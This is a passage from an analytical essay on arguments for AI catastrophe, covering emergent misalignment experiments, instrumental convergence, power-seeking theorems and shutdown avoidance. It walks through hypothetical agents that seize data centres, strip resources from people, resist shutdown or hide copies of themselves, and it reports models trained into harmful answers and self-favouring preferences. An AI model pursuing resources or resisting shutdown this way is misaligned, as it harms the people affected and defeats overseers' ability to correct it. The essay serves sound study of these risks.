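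Developers can test part of this dispute in practice. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes describing the behaviour we want with a family of imperfect measures, then judging a model by measures that its developers left out of training. A model that had learned to please one group of graders would probably do badly on a measure those graders had nothing to do with, while a model that had learned to be honest should do well. The test would be much less useful if the model recognised it as a test.

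### When narrow training changes values broadly

Training a language model on one narrow behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and trained them further on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote unsafe code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the unsafe code as educational.

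The educational examples suggest that the code itself was not the problem. A teacher who shows a class how a lock fails behaves differently from a locksmith who secretly fits a bad one, and the models apparently learned something about the second kind of conduct. Some researchers concluded that the models had acquired an evil persona. Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, and even on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

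*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread is uneven and fairly predictable. The study tested 12 combinations of six models and four sets of training examples: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Before the harmful training, the researchers measured the distance between each of 822 real users' questions and the training examples in the original model's internal representations. After the training, questions closer to the examples tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. For the original models' answers, the correlation was −0.07.

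These figures are averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so they overstate how well anyone could predict a single answer. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with a human reader's (a correlation of about 0.6). But the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations, and other work supports it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which questions would go badly. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

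The form of the training examples also affects how broadly a model becomes misaligned. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that gave equally bad answers, the broad misalignment fell sharply. Across all their datasets, the code form was on average about half as effective at causing it as the conversational form. They also found that harmful training has a different effect from telling a model to play an evil character. Harmfully trained models gave milder answers on questions further from the training examples, while models playing the evil character did not. This is evidence against the idea that harmful training simply makes a model adopt an evil character.

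It remains unclear how lasting the change is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

These experiments support Bostrom's thesis about what is possible. Researchers following Betley and colleagues' method count a bad answer only if it is also coherent, so the models could still write sensible replies while their apparent values got worse. However, the models acquired values that villains in human writing already have, so the experiments don't show that a model could come to care only about the digits of pi.

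These experiments are weaker evidence for strong orthogonality. A modest amount of extra training made a capable model behave badly, which suggests that bad values can be easy to add. But the model had first become capable through ordinary training on human text, and the experiments don't measure how hard it would be to build an equally capable model with strange values from the start.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model's values are linked to one another, because a small change in one value brought other changes with it. The experiments don't compare more and less intelligent models to see whose values are better, so they aren't evidence against the independence of intelligence and goals. In the same way, finding that people who like opera also tend to like ballet wouldn't show whether clever people like either.

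The links matter for step 2. The counting argument is most persuasive if developers have to get every value right separately. If values come in clusters, a model that learns to be honest and considerate in many situations may also behave well in situations nobody thought of. Clustering also makes some mistakes more dangerous, because developers who reward carelessness in one task may get worse behaviour in similar tasks.

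### Whether abler models have more coherent goals

An agent with a bad goal is more dangerous if it pursues that goal consistently. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checked whether a single utility function could explain the choices. No utility function can explain preferences that run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller. Larger models gave more coherent answers, but some of their preferences were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

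This result fits Taylor's view better than the view that goals are completely independent of intelligence. More capable models had more consistent preferences, but consistency doesn't determine what an agent prefers. The choices were also hypothetical, so a model might choose differently when acting as an agent with something to gain.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, examines models' mistakes instead. Suppose two accountants each lose £1,000 of a client's money in a year. One sends it to the same private account in regular instalments and the other loses it through scattered errors, so only the first seems to have a goal. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and measured how much of their error was consistent and how much varied between runs. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more its errors varied. The effect of model size depended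 on the task, but in several settings larger models made less consistent errors than smaller ones.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers about what it prefers and still act incoherently during a long task. Together they make a superintelligence steadily pursuing one wrong goal look less inevitable, though they don't rule it out. Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that is inconsistent, which can grow even as a model's total error shrinks. Developers are also working hard to make agents reliable over long tasks, and greater reliability would make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous.

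### Whether safe motives must be human-like

According to MIRI, training produces a tangle of strange drives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence with such drives would most want a world that is worthless to people, and would be able to create it. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic when he published his essay, finds strange drives plausible and accepts that it would be disastrous to let an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals reshape the whole future. But he argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they could trust with the whole future.

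It is easier to train an AI to refuse to take control from people, because this depends on the AI's attitude to particular acts. Image classifiers sometimes make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI could have a notion of taking control that no person would share and still refuse in every case that arises.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI with some reason to take over may still decide not to, because it is fairly content with what it can get honestly, dislikes the methods it would have to use, or fears the consequences of failure.

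In the earlier example, Bostrom's pi agent got 10 from staying on its own computer, while an attempt to seize the data centre with a 60% chance of success was worth 18.4. Suppose training has also given the agent an aversion to stealing that lowers the value of the attempt by 9. The attempt is now worth only 9.4, so the agent stays put. If its chance of success rises to 90%, the attempt is worth 27.1 − 9 = 18.1, which is more than 10, so the agent makes the attempt despite the aversion. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would be so easy that any slight benefit would justify it. He expects that assumption to fail for AIs of intermediate ability, especially if people limit the AIs' opportunities to take over.

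An AI might instead treat some acts as ruled out, without weighing them against digits. Carlsmith compares this with a person who won't lie now, even to avoid telling five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies. An AI that treated following instructions this way would let people shut it down today, even though it could then follow no instructions tomorrow. Some theorists consider such agents incoherent because they don't pursue one fixed utility function over time. Carlsmith answers that this incoherence may be only a small disadvantage, just as charm and energy help most people's careers more than perfectly consistent preferences do.

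But companies also want AIs to pursue ambitious results over months or years. An AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for plans that its idea of lawbreaking doesn't cover, and a cleverer AI will find more of them. If that idea is alien, people will also find it harder to predict which plans the AI will accept. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusals of this kind could hold, but he still thinks relying on them in AIs cleverer than we are would be extremely dangerous.

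## Why more resources help with almost any goal

If more resources help with almost any final goal (step 3 of the argument), we could predict part of an AI's behaviour without knowing in advance what final goal it will end up with. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving, where people have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point.

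The claim could fail for goals that need only a limited amount of resources. A driver going to the next village already has enough petrol, and even one crossing a continent stops filling the tank when it is full. Resources would bring an agent into conflict with people only if it kept finding uses for more of them.

### The chess robot's budget

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could get computing power by breaking into computers and money by robbing banks, and its utility function doesn't penalize either.

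Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency the robot will act on unless something in its goals counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge like hunger, which willpower can sometimes resist. The robot seeks money because it has calculated that money would help it win more games, not because it craves money.

Extra money is useful to the robot because the robot can spend it wherever it helps most. Suppose the robot divides a monthly budget between processors and tutors. If the last £100 spent on processors adds three wins and the last £100 spent on tutors adds one, the robot should move money from tutors to processors until the last £100 spent on each adds the same number of wins. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. More money stops being useful only when the robot has no improvements left to buy, and even a robot that can't play any better could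 build a second robot and win twice as many games.

Omohundro also expects such systems to acquire resources quickly, because getting a resource sooner lets them use it for longer and stop others from using it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a slow plan gives more things a chance to go wrong. Some effects of the drive for resources would be welcome, such as better solar power and less waste. But if somebody else already owns a resource, Omohundro's list of ways to get it ranges from trade to theft and murder. He recommends giving such systems cooperative goals and creating laws that keep them in check, as laws do with human sociopaths.

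The robot in this example has a use for a bank's money largely because it wants to win as many games as possible. A robot that wanted to win one game against a beginner would have little use for the money. Omohundro claims that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, but the chess robot illustrates this only for goals that an agent can always achieve more fully.

### When gathering becomes cheap

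Bostrom considers another reason to doubt that an AI would keep gathering resources. People collect far more than they need to live on, often for social reasons such as gaining status, friends or a partner. A superintelligence without these social reasons might want only enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world to live in.

In "The Superintelligent Will", Nick Bostrom argues that the usefulness of a resource depends on technology. Uranium, for example, was of little use in 1800. With mature technology, an agent could use almost any matter and energy for almost any purpose. It could run its mind faster or for longer, create new lives, keep backup copies of itself or build defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of resources.

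Technology would also make resources easier to get. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from material it finds. If each probe builds two new ones, the fortieth generation after the first has more than a trillion members. The agent has to build only one successful probe itself, so even resources of very little value could be worth collecting.

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, would have reasons to harvest the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using what it has at home, and it could surround its home with ever stronger defences.

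Suppose an agent's only goal is to preserve one garden. A first ring of defences lowers the chance of losing the garden by one in a hundred, a second by one in ten thousand and a third by one in a million. The third ring adds very little protection, but it may still be worth building if self-copying machines can make it from asteroids the agent has no other use for, because the agent then gives up almost nothing. An agent that only wants to preserve one garden could therefore take resources from everywhere else.

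An impatient agent can still have reason to keep expanding because, as Bostrom points out, it discounts the resources it will spend in the future as well as those it will gain. Suppose it values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait for them. Resources it gets in a thousand years are then worth less than a twenty-thousandth as much to it as resources it gets today, and its territory can't grow fast enough to make up for this forever, because nothing travels faster than light. But if launching a probe uses one unit of resources and brings in five units ten years later, the return is worth about 4.5 times the resources used, whether the launch is today or in a thousand years.

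Bostrom limits the argument in several ways. Agents without this technology may find that collecting more resources isn't worth the effort. An agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything. A superintelligence that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that Bostrom says we don't fully understand.

Probes could also be dangerous to the agent that launches them. Bostrom notes in a footnote that even an unopposed superintelligence might avoid some technologies, and one reason he gives is that they might threaten its own stability. A trillion self-copying machines, many of them light years away, could develop goals of their own and return as rivals. An agent that wanted only to protect its garden would have to weigh this risk, and might decide that launching fewer probes, or none, was safer. The risk matters less to the pi agent,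 which has much more to gain from expanding.

### A model of regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns these arguments into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. Events in one region affect another only by changing the agent's resources.

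The agent divides its resources among the regions, and it can't use the same resource in two regions at once. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include machines and know-how as well as metal and energy, so a rocket is a resource that lets the agent act in a distant region. The agent can always do nothing, which needs no resources.

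The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, s. Its utility is U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on that state. The agent carries out the plan with the highest total utility among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the same whatever happens there. It may still act in that region, but only to get resources for use elsewhere.

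Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it uses, and at least one action also produces new resources. They have in mind projects such as building solar panels, which eventually supply more energy than it took to make them.

Now take a region i to which the agent is indifferent, and let u be the best total it can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from i. The main theorem has four conditions:

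1. Region i contains a cheap lunch.
2. The agent has a plan b for the other regions that leaves spare whatever resources the cheap lunch needs.
3. The cheap lunch produces the extra resources that b needs, by the time b needs them.
4. Plan b achieves a total greater than u.

If all four conditions hold, every optimal plan includes taking new resources from region i. This is because a plan that takes nothing from region i gets at most u from the other regions. The agent can do better by combining b with the cheap lunch, and it loses nothing in region i because it doesn't care what happens there.

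Without the third and fourth conditions, the result is weaker. If the agent is indifferent to region i and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Another optimal plan might take nothing from it, since the agent may have no use for those resources.

The theorem also extends to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If plan b achieves more than u + Δ, and the other conditions still hold, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

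### A data centre and a valley

An invented example with two regions illustrates the conditions. The pi agent runs a data centre in a desert, and people farm the valley next door. The agent wants the data centre to compute digits of pi and doesn't care what happens to the valley. It has 20 units of energy, each enough to compute a trillion digits. It could cover the valley with solar panels, which would take 4 units to build and supply 12 units before the computers wear out.

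If the agent leaves the valley alone, it computes 20 trillion digits. If it builds the panels first, it uses 4 of its 20 units of energy and gains 12, which leaves 28 units, enough for 28 trillion digits. All four conditions hold: the panels supply more energy than they use, the agent can spare 4 units before it starts computing, the extra energy arrives in time, and 28 trillion digits is more than 20 trillion. So the agent covers the valley with panels, and the people who live there lose their farms.

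The table shows how the agent's choice depends on its costs, its other opportunities and how much it cares about the valley. Each number is the agent's total utility, with a trillion digits counting as 1.

| Situation | Leaves the valley alone | Takes the valley | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels cost 4 units | 20 | 28 | Takes it |
| Guards raise the cost to 13 | 20 | 19 | Leaves it |
| Asteroids supply another 1,000 units | 1,020 | 1,028 | Takes it |
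| The agent values an untouched valley at 5 | 25 | 28 | Takes it |
| The agent values an untouched valley at 10 | 30 | 28 | Leaves it |

The people are safe from an indifferent agent if taking the valley would use more units than the 12 it would supply. Guards, distance or difficult ground could each make that true, even if the agent would win a fight.

The asteroids give the agent far more resources but don't protect the valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this point against the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. An agent that can get 1,000 units from asteroids can still get another 8 by taking the valley. Asteroids would protect the valley only if the agent had to choose between the two, perhaps because it had only one team of construction robots. But it could use some of its new energy to build a second team.

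Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth would be worth taking. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it contains around 100 million joules. On these figures, burning every plant and animal would give an agent about as much energy as the sun delivers to the same land in ten days. Over a longer period, the sunlight would provide far more energy, so the agent would have more reason to want the land than the living things on it.

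The model also includes trade as an action the agent can take in the valley. Suppose the agent could gain a net 6 units of energy by doing useful work for the farmers. That is less than the 8 units it gains by taking the valley, so it still prefers to take it. If guards raise the energy it must spend on the panels from 4 units to 7, taking the valley gains it only 5, and it prefers to trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would cooperate for as long as cooperation gained it more than force. They think this is reasonable to expect only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

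### How much the model proves

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

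Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, while the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. The agent burns all four of the people's cells and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111. In general, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the people's region has cells, every optimal plan burns all but perhaps one of the people's cells.

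If the agent also wants 1s in the people's region, it burns cells there or changes them into 1s until at most one 0 is left, so the people still lose their pattern. An agent can therefore care about what happens in a region without protecting the people in it. But an agent that gave enough weight to the original pattern would preserve it, as the pi agent does in the last row of the table.

In the model, spare resources never do harm, but a real agent might have to store them, guard them and hide them from rivals. The model's agent also judges only how the universe ends up, not how it got there. This makes it hard to represent the kind of AI that Carlsmith hopes for, which would refuse to seize power no matter what it stood to gain.

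The theorem also compares a stock of resources only with a larger one that contains all of the first. In practice, getting one thing often means giving up another. An agent that trades a copper mine for a power station has more energy and less copper, and we can't say whether it is better off without knowing its goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it.

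Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent knows the consequences of every action it could take and always finds the best plan. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own destruction awkward to represent. They think a less perfect system would probably take the same resources if it were powerful enough and could work out how, but they can't use their model to predict when a particular system would start. They admit the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are most useful for identifying what would have to be false for an indifferent agent to leave people alone.

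### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument relies on the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) objects that whether this is true depends on what it means to promote a goal, which the argument's supporters haven't explained.

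One natural definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes your goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. This definition needs a baseline to compare the chance of success against, and Sharadin argues that no fixed baseline works.

For example, we might compare the chance of success after an act with the chance just before it. Sharadin imagines an academic called Artie who wants tenure, a permanent university job. Artie has a 95% chance of getting it by publishing regularly, 75% by publishing occasionally and 0.1% by never publishing. Artie is conscientious, so the chances of choosing these options are 88%, 10% and 2%. Before Artie chooses, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. If Artie decides to publish occasionally, it falls to 75%. By this standard, publishing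 occasionally works against getting tenure, which is absurd when the alternative might be to publish nothing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare an act with a specific alternative, because it makes no sense to ask whether the act promotes a goal without one. For example, publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

This makes some alarming claims much less alarming. In Sharadin's example, a man called Brett would do better to eat human flesh than poison, for almost any goal he might have. That is no reason to fear Brett, because he will probably never have to choose between the two.

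Sharadin thinks Bostrom's claim has the same weakness. Almost any goal is more likely to succeed if an agent acquires extreme resources rather than none. But an agent will rarely have only those two options, and we could make such cases rarer by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. Sharadin denies the much more worrying claim that almost any goal is more likely to succeed with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class shouldn't acquire a fortune.

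It can be hard to tell in advance what counts as a moderate amount of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. When AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, it needed far less than that. But an agent that didn't know how hard the proof would be might have gathered more than it needed as a precaution.

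Sharadin has two replies about goals with no natural end, such as calculating the digits of pi. The first is that even if extreme resources would help with all such goals, Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are of this kind. The second is that having a fortune is different from pursuing one. Sharadin would gladly have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because doing so is difficult and could end in disaster.

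Another theory defines promoting a goal as making the world more like the goal. If you want to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain you count promotes your goal. An agent that acquires a million computers hasn't yet counted any sand, so on this theory it hasn't promoted the goal. But by the same reasoning, packing an umbrella on a sunny morning wouldn't promote your goal of staying dry, so the theory can't fully explain what makes something a means to an end. Sharadin accepts that the theory's supporters usually combine it with some account of probability.

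### Agents that compare expected utilities

The best reply to Sharadin is that an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a separate notion of promotion. It compares all its options with one another and chooses the one with the highest expected utility, which avoids the problem of choosing a standard of comparison.

In the earlier data-centre example, the pi agent stayed on its own computer when it had a 20% chance of seizing the data centre, but tried to seize it when the chance was 60%. It could have stayed on its own computer in both cases, so the calculation already includes Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them. Pursuing them is the better choice when the chance of success is high enough, and a superintelligence would have a better chance than most agents.

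Expected utility is also a better measure than the probability of success of what promotes the pi agent's goal. The agent's utility depends on how many digits it calculates, so it prefers a bigger computer. But a bigger computer can't make the agent more likely to finish, because the digits of pi never end and the probability of calculating them all is zero whatever the agent does.

Sharadin and Finnur Dellsén develop a theory that allows for this in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. They take a weighted average of how well the world would fit a desire in each of an act's possible outcomes. The act with the higher average promotes the desire better. If we measure fit by the number of digits and weight each outcome by its probability, this is the comparison the pi agent makes. Seizing the data centre then promotes its goal better than staying put when the chance of success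 is 60%, and worse when it is 20%.

But the objection still shows that Bostrom's conclusion depends on what the agent wants and what else it could do. Sharadin's conclusion about the stick of gum also follows from expected utility. If a dollar is enough to buy the gum, a million dollars adds no expected utility, so trying to get it is a mistake if doing so has even a small downside. Bostrom argues, however, that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made them properly. To show that *almost any* goal gives an agent a reason to gather extreme resources, we would need to know what proportion of goals are like calculating pi rather than buying gum.

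Sharadin's suggestion of a basic income also works better for some agents than for others. It would satisfy an agent that wanted gum. Suppose the income let the pi agent get 12 trillion digits, rather than 10 trillion, without seizing the data centre, and that the agent would lose the income if it tried to seize it. The agent would then make the attempt only if its chance of success was at least about 38%, rather than 31%. The income would help while the agent was weak, but it would not deter an agent that expected to succeed.

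An agent with many goals has some use for unlimited resources if even one of those goals is open-ended, like calculating pi. Suppose an AI has a hundred goals, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. So almost every agent could have an open-ended goal even if such goals were rare. This is a serious answer to Sharadin's point that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are open-ended, though agents with only a few goals would be much less likely to have one that is.

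However, an agent that has a reason to do something won't necessarily do it. Sharadin thinks any reason to gather extreme resources would usually be extremely weak. An AI that slightly preferred more digits but had ninety-nine other goals, many involving people, might leave the valley to its farmers.

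## What the mathematics of random goals shows

Being a billionaire might help the philosopher Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one. Trying would take time that he values more than the money, and he might well fail. Sharadin noted this difference between having a fortune and pursuing one.

People often blur this difference by saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources. Gallow points out that this could mean either that resources would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue them. We can predict what the AI will do only from the second claim. The first is easy to defend because anything useful is worth having if the AI gives up nothing to get it. This is also true of birthday candles, which nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard.

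Gathering resources has drawbacks. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would be a mistake, because it would delay the milk. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be very small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right. How much an agent minds the drawbacks does depend on its desires, but a more capable agent can seize a data centre with less energy and less risk of failure, whatever it wants.

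Several researchers have tried to infer what an agent will do from which acts are useful, without specifying the agent's goal. They ask what share of all possible goals would favour a given act. If nearly all goals favour gathering resources, we should expect an agent with an unknown goal to gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead started with a particular goal and worked out when it would lead an agent to strip the resources from a region it didn't care about.

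### A definition of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats the world as something like a board game, with a finite number of states as the squares. At each step the agent makes a move that takes it to another state or leaves it where it is, and chance may affect where it lands. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward whenever it is in that state.

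The agent may care less about later rewards. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures its patience. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that gives the agent the largest total reward after this discounting.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

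POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1.

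Suppose a robot can either step into a cupboard, where it shuts down for good, or go down a corridor to a library, a workshop or a greenhouse. It stays forever in whichever place it picks. Each of the four places has a random reward between 0 and 1. The cupboard has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, because the robot has no further choices there. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

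### What "most" goals means

The figures for power depend on the distribution we draw rewards from, and nobody knows which distribution is right for an AI's goals. Turner and colleagues therefore count relabellings, which are the different ways to assign one reward function's numbers to the states.

Suppose the robot's four possible final places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers. In six of them, the cupboard gets the 4, and a robot that cares only about its average reward in the long run shuts itself down. In the other 18, it goes down the corridor. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four. This fraction is the same for any four different numbers, and for any random draw that treats the four places alike. With a thousand rooms off the corridor, shutdown would be best one time in 1,001.

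In this work, "most" reward functions favour an act over an alternative if, for any reward function you start with, at least as many of its relabellings favour the act as favour the alternative. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the relabellings.

The proof matches every vote for shutdown with a vote against it. If a relabelling makes the cupboard best, swapping the cupboard's number with the library's gives a relabelling that makes the library best. More generally, suppose two options have no long-run outcomes in common, and the outcomes of one can be renamed so that they all fit inside the outcomes of the other. Then the option with the larger set of outcomes can't lose the vote.

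Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying alive leads to many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions make it best to turn away from a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

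This isn't true by definition, even though power is the ability to get what you want, because the move that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In a small example in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. More long-run outcomes can be reached from the northern state, but for most goals it is a detour. Similarly, you could fly to more cities from a large airport than from a small one, but you wouldn't go there first if the small one had a direct flight to your destination.

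### From perfect agents to trained ones

No real system follows an optimal policy, one that never makes a mistake. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar results hold for many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as they are retargetable, meaning that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another.

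In a version of Pac-Man with only three possible endings (the ghost, an apple and a cherry), there are six ways to assign the endings values of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that picks the highest-valued ending goes to the ghost under two of these assignments and to a fruit under the other four. Each assignment that leads to the ghost has two partners that lead to a fruit, made by swapping the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's. In general, if every assignment that leads to one set of outcomes has n partners of its own that lead to another set, assignments that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least n to 1.

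The result applies to so many programs that we can learn little from it about motives. A program that picks one of the three endings by rolling a die meets the condition, because it gets a fruit two times in three whatever its settings, but it has no desire to stay alive. A program that always runs into the ghost doesn't meet the condition, because no change of settings redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method must be able to produce systems for many different tasks.

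Developers, however, train a system until it does what they want, rather than picking its settings at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent in the coin game, for example, could have learned to want the coin or to reach the end of the level.

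The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the new states didn't affect its training, so we can reassign them freely and the goal will still fit that training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if the agent is patient enough and can reach n new states that it can keep returning to, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

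The proof again swaps rewards. If shutdown is best, it must have a higher reward than any of the nine other states, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect each of the others repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of the nine therefore makes carrying on the better choice. There are nine such swaps, and each produces a different goal.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask other researchers to relax them. One assumption is that no reward is negative, so an agent can never lose anything by continuing. If it lost a point at every step, it might do better to stop.

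They also assume that training picks at random from the goals that fit the training record. This is harder to accept because it repeats the mistake Belrose and Pope found in the counting argument. A model that has been polite to thousands of customers will probably be polite to the next one, even though suddenly becoming rude would fit its training record equally well.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking power

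Thorstad argues that even if the theorems of Turner and colleagues are right, they concern the wrong behaviour. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems that would permanently take power from humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to take power, but it doesn't show that an AI would try.

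Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Their definition of power doesn't imply taking resources from others either. It means being in a good position to achieve your goals, which, as Thorstad notes, is just as useful if your goal is to save the whales.

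This objection is correct as a reading of the theorems. Resistance to shutdown is still a serious problem, because people who can't switch off an AI with the wrong goal may not be able to correct it. An agent that wants to stay on also has some reason to weaken whoever controls the switch. But it could protect itself in other ways, such as by being too useful to turn off or by hiding a copy of itself, and the theorems give no reason to expect a takeover rather than one of these.

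### Counting sheep

Thorstad next supposes that developers offer the robot Dreamland instead of a single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of states that the robot can move around in freely but never leave. All it does there is run a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

In the robot example, suppose we replace the cupboard with nine dream rooms and change nothing else. With the library, workshop and greenhouse, there are now 12 final places, and a dream room has the highest reward in nine out of 12 relabellings. The robot therefore gives up its influence over the rest of the world 75% of the time, up from 25%.

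Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then the danger would be easy to remedy, since we could give every AI a Dreamland to go to. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that the dream rooms are much the same and would value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it means giving up the method of counting states. If nine rooms can count as one, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is one state and staying alive is many.

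The answer is surely right about the agents people worry about. Bostrom's pi agent gets no digits from counting sheep in any of the nine rooms, so adding a tenth wouldn't tempt it. But we know this from what the agent wants, not from the number of rooms.

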